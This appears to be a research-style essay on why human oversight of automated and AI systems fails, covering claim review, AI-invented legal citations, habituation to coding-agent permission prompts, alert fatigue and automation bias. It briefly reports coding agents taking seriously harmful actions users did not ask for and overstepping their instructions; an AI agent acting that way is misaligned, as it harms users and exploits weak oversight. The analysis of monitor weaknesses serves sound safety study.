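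Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At four minutes each, it would take 20,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 60 doctors over the two months. The executive who had built the system acknowledged that reviewing every rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Before the list existed, Cigna often just paid these claims, because a proper review cost more than the bill.

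Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases each had cleared. Patients were unlikely to challenge a doctor's mistakes, since the company expected only 5% of them to appeal. One patient who appealed, himself a physician, took seven months to get a $350 blood test covered. Opening a patient's file therefore took time a doctor could have spent clearing more cases, and brought the doctor almost no personal benefit.

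Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. The company didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers, and former employees told ProPublica that the figures on the scorecards were denials. The program was a list of rules, not a modern AI model, but a doctor signing off on an AI system's recommendations could face the same incentives.

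It is harder to explain as a rational choice why lawyers file AI citations without checking them, because courts penalize them personally. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four cases invented by AI. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that a federal judge had asked him or her for copies of the cases. The lawyer sent 1,395 pages of case law that didn't include them, and admitted using AI only under questioning at a hearing. The federal court imposed a $7,500 penalty. The suspension was also for serious misconduct towards other clients, so it doesn't show how severely a lawyer with a clean record would be punished for citing four invented cases.

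Even the $7,500 penalty should have made checking worthwhile. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, looking each one up takes a minute, and the lawyer bills $300 an hour. The check takes 20 minutes, and the penalty equals 25 hours, or 1,500 minutes, of billed work. If looking a case up always shows whether it exists, checking is worthwhile once the chance of a penalty exceeds 1.3%. Some penalties are much larger. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawsuit in which the judge also ended the case as a sanction. A lawyer who skips the check must either believe the risk is tiny or not have considered it.

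When a document arrives an hour before it is due, a proper check may mean missing the deadline, which can be far worse than losing the minutes spent reading. Late arrival may also reduce the reviewer's blame for missed errors. In a Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief containing invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third, who was local counsel, said that the filing had arrived at the last minute, but took responsibility for the errors. Leniency seems fair to someone who had no time to check, but if courts made it a rule, the last lawyer to sign would have less reason to insist on seeing a brief early.

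An employer can make checking more worthwhile for reviewers without punishing anyone. Setting aside time for checking lowers *c*. Seeding errors, if reviewers get feedback on them, raises both the error rate reviewers expect and the consequences of missing one.

### A legal duty to oversee

Lawmakers can also require oversight directly, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does for high-risk AI systems. In Naito's summary, the people overseeing a system must be able to monitor how it operates and to detect and address anomalies. The article also mentions that overseers should be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

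The duty doesn't apply yet. The EU had planned to enforce it from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed it. Under the amended EU AI Act's *Article 113*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed fields, which include education and employment, according to the law firm Garrigues. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

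In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. He also argued that requiring it anyway makes flawed algorithms look legitimate without fixing them.

The break-even formula suggests a further weakness in a duty to make overseers capable of finding errors. The duty raises *d*, but it doesn't give overseers more time or make them bear more of the loss, and neither does awareness of automation bias alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists ways a workflow can fail even when it includes a person: the person may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check or lack the authority to stop anything.

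One reply to Green is that people's ability to oversee AI depends on how the oversight is set up. The 60% refusal rate in the permission-prompt study described earlier is far from perfect, but still useful. A mandate for human oversight also gives regulators a rule to enforce. When ProPublica described Cigna's system to Maryland's insurance regulator, the regulator said that doctors who were rubber-stamping the software's output would have trouble complying with state law.

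But Cigna's history also supports Green. The company had been using the system for more than a decade by then, and its own lawyers had approved it, according to a former executive. A legal duty to review cases changes a reviewer's incentives only if someone measures whether the reviews happen. A regulator could ask for the average time per decision, or the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, without reopening individual cases.

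### Reviewers who misjudge the odds or don't calculate

Reviewers act on the error rate they perceive, which is too low when their checks miss errors. Suppose the true error rate is 8% for the earlier reviewer, whose checks find 60% of errors. Checking an output takes 4 minutes and saves an expected 5.8, so it is worth the time. But the reviewer finds errors in only 4.8% of outputs. If they take that as the error rate, they will conclude that checking is not worth the time and stop. They will then find no errors at all, which seems to confirm the decision, and only an outside complaint is likely to correct it.

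Trusting the AI too much also wastes more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's model, with the example figures given earlier, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of work per draft, but the missed errors turn that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is wastes only 7 minutes. These figures apply when the true error rate is high enough that even the trusting reviewer checks a little. A manager who doesn't know the error rate should therefore lean towards more checking until there is enough evidence to stop. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 audited drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. The organisation in the first example would need about 1,350 to be equally confident that the rate is below its break-even point of 0.22%.

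Professional pride can instead push people to put in effort that does harm. Dell'Acqua told one group of recruiters that their algorithm had been right more than 99% of the time, and they still went against it in about 15% of cases. The more experienced recruiters gained less from this algorithm than the others did. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that making participants worry about how competent they looked made them 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow an AI they knew to be 85% accurate. Their own answers were right only about 25% of the time when they went against the AI, and their overall performance fell by 2.7 points.

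An analyst can fit pride into the formula by counting embarrassment as part of *L*. A doctor who reads every draft because signing an unread note would feel shameful then has a large *L*, and so does a recruiter who would feel redundant if the machine were always right. But if the analyst can add any feeling to *L* after seeing what somebody did, the formula will fit any choice and so can't be used to predict one. It is more useful for predicting what happens when an organisation changes one measurable term, such as the minutes a check takes, and keeps the others fixed.

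The formula also assumes that the reviewer decides whether to check. A new user of a coding agent may well consider whether a command is worth reading. By the eightieth prompt of the day, the same user may click yes without considering this, and would click just as quickly if the next command were obviously dangerous. Raising the penalty for mistakes won't help much then, because the user has to notice that a prompt is different before weighing the consequences of approving it.

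## Repeated approval prompts and habituation

*Habituation* is the weakening of attention to a signal that a person sees repeatedly. It is involuntary, so it can affect even a developer who believes that every command should be checked.

### How a prompt becomes a cue for clicking

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation with a theory from neuroscience. When someone first sees a warning, the brain stores a mental model of it and automatically compares the next warning with that model. If the two are similar, the person pays less attention to the new warning and relies on the memory. Attention increases again if a warning looks different, or if the person has had a break from a familiar one, because the stored model fades during the break.

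After enough repetitions, users of a coding agent also learn to click yes as soon as the prompt appears, because yes is nearly always the right answer and gets the agent moving again. Only the command changes between prompts, and it may take up just a line or two, so a prompt to delete a database looks much like a prompt to list some files.

People start paying less attention to a repeated warning almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found a large drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centres the second time people saw a warning, and further drops after that. Vance and colleagues later scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes as they rated the severity of warnings, each shown four times a day. Their eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and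 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

People in a scanner have nothing at stake, so the same researchers also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students used an app store on their own phones, where they had to install and rank three apps each weekday. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they should always refuse, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data, and the researchers had warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps with those permissions.

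For one group, the warning always looked the same, although the permissions listed in it varied. These students refused 87% of the dangerous apps at the start and 55% after three weeks, although participants saw only about five warnings a day. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%. This effect compounds, so the modelled odds of refusing fell from about 8 to 1 at the start to about 1.2 to 1 after 71 warnings, the average number over the three weeks.

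A second group of students, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, still refused 76% of the dangerous apps at the end. Both groups could have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a dangerous app, so that alone doesn't explain the difference between them. Participants also still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey afterwards, they rated their concern at an average of 6 out of 7 for the dangerous permissions and 2 for the safe ones. More than a third of the warnings listed a dangerous permission, so students often had good reason to refuse. A habit of clicking yes should form more easily with a coding agent, whose commands are mostly harmless.

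### Habits that carry over from other boxes

People can also be habituated to a prompt they have never seen before. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more likely users were to accept it blindly. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice made them less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of having to accept licence agreements before using a program had trained users to click. This explanation is an inference, because the experiment varied the dialog but not users' past exposure to such agreements.

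In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) also varied how many notices people had dismissed before a warning appeared. They recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. Some participants saw a security warning after the first picture. Others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 harmless notices about their score. The researchers randomly assigned when each person saw the warning, so differences between people are unlikely to explain the result.

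One of the warnings was a request for the user's location, which looked very similar to the score notices. The odds that participants would allow it were 2.6 times as high at the fifteenth position as at the first, a rise from about 25% of participants to about 46%. For two warnings that looked quite different from the notices, position made no significant difference. To check whether participants were simply getting tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People dismissed the duck no faster at the fifteenth position than at the first. The researchers concede that participants may have become more absorbed in the task, or better at it, which could also have made them dismiss boxes faster.

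A later paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study on the same effect. It argues that habituation to routine notices can carry over to warnings even when a person can consciously tell them apart. If so, other programs may already have partly habituated a developer to the prompts of a newly installed coding agent, and approving 79 harmless commands would make the developer more likely to approve a dangerous one.

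### Warnings that people heed

Some warnings remain useful despite habituation. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings during ordinary browsing in Chrome and Firefox. The table shows the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the page.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
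| Site may be a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six warnings. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, but many identity warnings came from harmless sites with faulty settings.

The gap between Firefox's 33% and Chrome's 70% for identity warnings suggests that design matters too. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site by default, while Chrome showed the warning at every visit. Part of the gap therefore arises because Chrome counted the same decision repeatedly. Suppose a user turns back from one suspect site and visits another nine times. The user would see two warnings in Firefox and click through one, or 50%, but would see ten in Chrome and click through nine, or 90%. Akhawe and Felt also suspected that Chrome's users paid less attention to each warning because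 they saw more of them.

In Chrome, 56% of these warnings were for the most frequent type of identity error, and users clicked through 82% of those. Another 18% were for expired certificates, and users clicked through 57% of those. Users also clicked through the frequent error faster, with about half of the click-throughs coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. This is what habituation would predict, although an expired certificate may get more attention for another reason, because it can appear on a site that worked normally the week before.

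People also ignore prompts because they are busy, even when the prompts aren't repeated. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* describes a study in which 74% of people ignored a security message that appeared as they were about to close a web page. The figure was 79% for people watching a video and 87% for people transferring a confirmation code. The researchers recommend waiting until the user isn't busy. Developers are often busy when a permission prompt appears, so even an unfamiliar one may get little attention.

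### Approval rates for commands and plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in early 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts. The company blamed *approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny after many requests for approval in a row. By August the approval rate had reached the 97% mentioned earlier, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Approval fatigue may have worsened, but newer models may also have proposed fewer objectionable commands. The mix of users may have changed too, as may the mix of commands that still needed approval, since many users had pre-approved whole classes of commands.

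Users of Claude Code are much more critical of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts, than of individual commands. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of plans. Each plan covers many commands, so users see fewer plans, and it describes the work in terms they care about.

Users may reject a safe plan because they want a simpler design, so the 39% isn't a catch rate. The contrast with commands is consistent with habituation, but plans probably also contain something to object to far more often.

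### The experiment with 1,053 testers

For its experiment with planted commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

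The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
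| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers would have added very little as a second check. If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they did worst on the commands where a second check was most needed.

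Anthropic published these results in the post announcing that its own automated check would become the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias.

The testers also had very little to lose. They weren't working on their own projects, so a folder deleted in the test environment wouldn't have affected them. In the break-even formula from the previous section, *L* was close to zero, and a tester who approved commands unread was arguably behaving rationally.

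Earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same problem. Akhawe and Felt describe one in which 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those logging in with their own passwords did. In another, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. Two laboratory studies of Firefox's identity warning found click-through rates of 55% to 80%, compared with 33% in ordinary use, although the warning's wording had changed in the meantime.

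Users working on their own projects would therefore probably stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But even if they approved these commands half as often as the testers did, they would stop only about 57%, compared with the classifier's 89%.

Anthropic also examined real-world Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These users had their own projects to protect. However, they chose how to run the agent, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. An AI model graded the harm, which adds some uncertainty.

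The classifier's 89% applies to commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action themselves. The experiment with planted commands provides little evidence about such people, because each tester saw only one. One tester in seven may have read every prompt and would have caught nearly everything, or all of them may have glanced at one prompt in seven. The difference matters to an employer, who could pick out careful readers and give them the job but couldn't rely on occasional glances.

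### Did the testers habituate?

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation is the obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people.

That would matter little if each tester saw the command at a randomly chosen point, as in the Batman experiment, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did. If the number of earlier prompts depended partly on how people worked, testers who clicked through quickly would have reached 50 prompts more often than those who stopped to read. The late group would then contain more careless people, and its catch rate would be lower even if nobody's attention had changed.

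This sorting would have to be strong to explain the whole decline. For example, if careful testers stopped 25% of dangerous commands throughout and hasty ones stopped 3%, the reported figures would require about 64% of the early group to be careful, but only 9% of the late group. Sorting on that scale is possible but seems extreme, so it probably explains only part of the decline. The rest could be due to habituation, tiredness or impatience to finish.

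Much of the habituation may also have happened before the first measurement. In the Batman experiment, people's reaction times to the score notices levelled off after about four notices. Vance and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, who showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more frequently cut the share who noticed to a third. A tester may therefore have stopped reading after ten prompts, even though that counts as early in a session of 60.

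The decline, whatever its cause, explains only a small part of the testers' poor results. If their catch rate had stayed at 17%, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and still approved more than 870. Shorter sessions might have prevented some of the decline, but testers were already approving five out of six dangerous commands near the start. Low stakes, habits from earlier work and difficulty in judging commands could all have contributed to those early approvals.

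### Careful with code, quick with commands

Developers' own accounts suggest that many don't read prompts closely in real work either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or outside services, at 36%.

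Half of the respondents (105 people) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of them still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other respondents was 67%, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

One likely reason is that code gives them something concrete to examine. Developers who inspected diffs, which show an agent's changes line by line, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action without close review. These included running destructive commands and reading secret files. A habit of checking exactly what will change may carry over from code to commands, or the same people may be careful about both.

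Developers who knew about the risks of agents did not review actions more carefully. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. A warning about the dangers of AI agents is therefore unlikely, on its own, to make developers read prompts more carefully.

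The survey relies on self-reports, and its respondents weren't a representative sample of developers. It also doesn't measure habituation. Approving web searches without close review may be sensible, and a developer who does so may still read every other prompt carefully.

Some developers may also supervise their agents in other ways. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Wu and colleagues also cite Claude Code usage records in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often than newcomers but interrupted the agent more often too. Watching the output works well when an agent has misunderstood the task, because the developer can stop it and correct the code. It helps much less after a command has deleted a database or sent a password to another server.

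## Rare errors and false alarms

A developer who watches an agent's output for signs of trouble is doing a job that psychologists have studied since the Second World War. In 1943, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts, Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes his laboratory version of the job, in which volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in short, regular steps and responded whenever it made a double step. After about 30 minutes, the limit that Bainbridge cited, they began to miss more double steps, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*.

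Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of such experiments. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling reviewers to check outputs carefully is therefore unlikely to help much by itself.

A double step is over in a moment, while most reviews keep the output on the screen until the reviewer answers. Reviewers can still miss errors because they have little reason to expect any when almost every output is fine. A tool that flags suspicious outputs can help, but if errors are rare, most of its flags will be false, and reviewers may learn to dismiss them.

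### Rare targets are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to search. This is called the *low-prevalence effect*. Their volunteers searched images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, published two years later, Fleck and Mitroff found nearly the same pattern when they asked people to look for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and fruit.

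Radiologists show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancers made up only about 1% of what the 14 radiologists saw. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours.

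| Share of targets missed | Target in 50% of images | Target in 10% | Target in 1–2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, volunteers | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Evans and colleagues, radiologists | 12% | – | 30% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in their normal work. In the later session, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible. The radiologists also knew that the later session was a study, so the share of cancers was not the only difference between the two settings. But if that affected their motivation, they should have tried harder in the clinic, where they believed patients were waiting for results. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* suggests that rarity might account for perhaps half of the cancers that screening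 misses.

Some kinds of target can also be rare even when targets overall are fairly common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. AI errors may vary in frequency in the same way. A doctor might correct one draft note in ten, usually for a clumsy phrase or a missing detail, but see a wrong dose only once a year.

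### Not seeing the error, or answering "fine" too readily

Psychologists separate two reasons a reviewer might miss an error. The first is low *sensitivity*, which means the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from acceptable ones. Sensitivity is measured as the difference in how suspicious the two kinds of output seem on average, in standard deviations. The second is a high *criterion*, the level of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects an output. A reviewer may notice that something looks odd but let it pass because it falls below that level. Raising the criterion reduces both catches and false alarms, while losing sensitivity reduces catches without reducing false alarms.

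Rarity mainly affects the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), and sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professionals didn't differ significantly from novices. Small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data, so the true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, but its direction is hardly in doubt.

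The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that "nothing there" was the correct answer. A developer gets similar feedback each time an approved command runs without causing harm. A doctor who signs a note seldom hears whether it was accurate, so this effect may be weaker in a clinic.

The radiologists' results fit this account less well. If only their criterion had changed, false alarms should have fallen from 27% to about 10% as misses rose from 12% to 30%, but they fell only to 20%. The radiologists may also have lost some sensitivity, although 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure.

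People miss some rare targets because they press the wrong key in haste. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their 20 volunteers press a key to reverse their previous answer. Corrections reduced the share of the rarest targets these volunteers missed from 27% to 10%, the same rate as when targets appeared in one image out of ten. They had noticed many of the targets just after answering "absent". But their answers took less than three seconds on average, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Permission prompts are more like the experiment because people answer them quickly, but reversing an approval doesn't help if the command has already run.

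Another explanation is that people stop paying attention when nothing turns up. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and on images that contained a target, minds wandered more in the group that saw few targets. In most analyses, rarity did little to help predict misses once the researchers had accounted for mind wandering, but they concluded that it probably also has some direct effect. The study relied on people's reports of their own thoughts, and its rare targets appeared in 10% of images, more often than cancers appear in a screening programme.

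The two accounts are hard to separate in practice. Klein and Feltmate point out that someone who stops looking for a while makes fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, which can look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Vigilance researchers have disagreed about criterion and sensitivity since 1963, partly for reasons like this. In many of their experiments, people raise almost no false alarms, so a stricter criterion can hardly reduce them. The only visible change is more misses, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

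The effect is hard to remove, whatever its mix of causes. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that failed to reduce or remove it: showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, filming them, splitting the image in half, and making them wait before answering. Results for having two people search each image are mixed. Adding extra targets with known answers did work, which is encouraging for the test images that airports already use.

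Rarity is unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the planted dangerous commands. People in search experiments usually miss only 30% to 40% of rare targets, even though they have to find them first. The testers didn't have to search, because the prompt showed them the dangerous command directly.

### The arithmetic of false flags

An organisation can try to catch rare errors by having software flag suspicious outputs for review. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and the software flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the acceptable ones. It flags 9 harmful outputs and about 50 of the 990 acceptable ones. The reviewer therefore receives about 59 flags, of which 9, or about 15%, are correct.

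In general, the share of flags that are right is

*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the error rate, *s* is the share of harmful outputs that the detector flags and *f* is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. With the same detector, the result depends heavily on *p*.

| Error rate | Harmful outputs flagged per 1,000 | Acceptable outputs flagged per 1,000 | Share of flags that are right |
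|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

If 1% of outputs contain errors, the detector in the example would have to correctly pass about 99.1% of acceptable outputs for half of its flags to be correct. It passes only 95%, so a perfect reviewer would dismiss 85% of its flags. A high dismissal rate, like a high approval rate, therefore doesn't prove carelessness.

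### Overridden drug alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with this problem. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn that the drug interacts with another or that the patient is allergic to it. Doctors override between 49% and 96% of such alerts, according to a review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). The usual explanation is *alert fatigue*, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing many that were false or irrelevant.

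Ancker and colleagues tested two versions of this explanation using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York. The first is that people with too much to process can't pick out the alerts that matter. The second is that people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The records covered three and a half years and included about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

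Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of accepting any given reminder. The chance was also 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders, while overall acceptance of drug alerts was below 1% and had little room to fall further.

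The researchers found no sign that new reminders lost their effect over time. Of the six they could follow from launch, only one showed an early peak followed by a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, and an earlier experiment with alerts about clinical trials found a decline from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The clinics had also used electronic records for years, so their staff may have been habituated to reminders in general before any of the six appeared.

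Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later repeats 88% of the time. This could reflect fatigue, or the same decision about the same patient. For example, if a patient has refused a vaccine, the doctor has good reason to dismiss the same reminder at the next visit. The study didn't assess whether any override was right.

Nanji and colleagues (2014) reviewed a sample of overridden drug alerts from outpatient care and classed 53% of the overrides as appropriate. The figure was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for alerts about drugs and kidney function. An overall override rate therefore combines two different situations. Doctors were mostly right to dismiss the allergy alerts, so the remedy there is to improve the alerts. But they were mostly wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts, perhaps because these came among so many alerts that deserved dismissal.

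If people override a smaller share of alerts after bad ones are removed, that doesn't necessarily mean they are paying more attention to the good ones. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it withdrew irrelevant drug alerts. Suppose the pharmacists had been accepting 7 alerts out of 100, and the hospital removed 50 that nobody ever accepted. They would then accept 7 out of 50, and the override rate would fall to 86% without any change in attention. Withdrawing the alerts would still have saved them time.

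Interviews with hospital staff suggest that some stop expecting alerts to help. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 study, one participant said the system's alerts weren't effective, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". Even without fatigue, this participant would probably pay no more attention to a correct alert than to any other.

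### Alarms in security centres

Companies employ analysts in security operations centres to investigate alarms about possible attacks on their networks. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The survey respondents confirmed that their tools produced many false alarms. The interviews showed that most alarms came from what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects an activity but the activity is legitimate. For example, an administrator who copies thousands of files for a backup may look much like a thief.

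Flags on AI agents have the same weakness. A detector can correctly report that a command deletes a folder and still raise a false alarm when the user asked for the deletion. Detecting deletions more accurately won't reduce these false alarms, because the detector needs information about what the user wanted.

There can be far more alarms than people can read. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, analysed 115 million network alerts that one centre logged over four years, about 79,000 a day. Reading each for ten seconds would take about 219 hours a day, the work of 27 analysts on eight-hour shifts. The centre had records of 227 true attacks over two decades, about 11 a year. Analysts at such a centre must ignore most alerts or have software sort them.

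When analysts do examine alerts, they can be fairly accurate. In a field study by Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), 12 security-centre staff made the right decision about 83% of the time. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of the catch rate when most alarms are false. In the earlier example of 58 flags, an analyst who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 85% of the time.

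### Automation bias

Reviewers can dismiss too many of a machine's warnings, but they can also make the opposite mistake of accepting its suggestions too readily, known as *automation bias*. This bias can lead a reviewer to act on a false flag, or to pass a harmful output because no flag appeared.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from breast screening, where computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram that may contain cancer. According to *The message matters*, readers miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly. When it fails to mark a cancer or marks the wrong place, readers miss more cancers than they would without it. Incorrect marks also lead them to recall more healthy women for further tests. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* notes that accurate software shrinks the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss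 targets more often when they are rare. The software can therefore reduce misses caused by rarity while its own errors cause others.

Software can therefore improve the overall result while making people worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose a reader working alone finds 70 out of 100 cancers. The software marks 80, and the reader confirms 76 of those. The reader also finds 8 of the 20 unmarked cancers, but might have found 14 without the software. The total rises from 70 to 84, but the reader now catches only 40% of the cancers that the software misses. That 40% is the important figure for a review step, because the reviewer is there to find the software's mistakes.

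Automation bias differs from lack of effort. A reviewer who approves a command unread has made no judgement about it, whereas one with automation bias may study the output for several minutes and still accept it, because the machine's answer has changed how they see the evidence. The test is whether the same reviewer, working equally hard, would have been right without seeing that answer. If so, seeing the answer caused the error, and more time or a bonus for accuracy may not help. Raters in the *Human-AI Complementarity* study described earlier relied on wrong AI advice just as much when a bonus was available.

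Evidence on when people see the software's marks supports this distinction. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reports that over-reliance is particularly strong when the marks are there from the start, and weaker when they appear only after the reader has made an initial decision. The advice is the same in both cases, but in the second the reader has an opinion to compare it with. The distinction isn't absolute, since a mark can also reduce effort by leading people to stop searching sooner.

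A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI should usually defer to it. Deference becomes a bias when the reviewer gives the AI more weight than its record justifies, or ignores clear evidence that it is wrong in a particular case.

### Doctors checking AI-drafted messages

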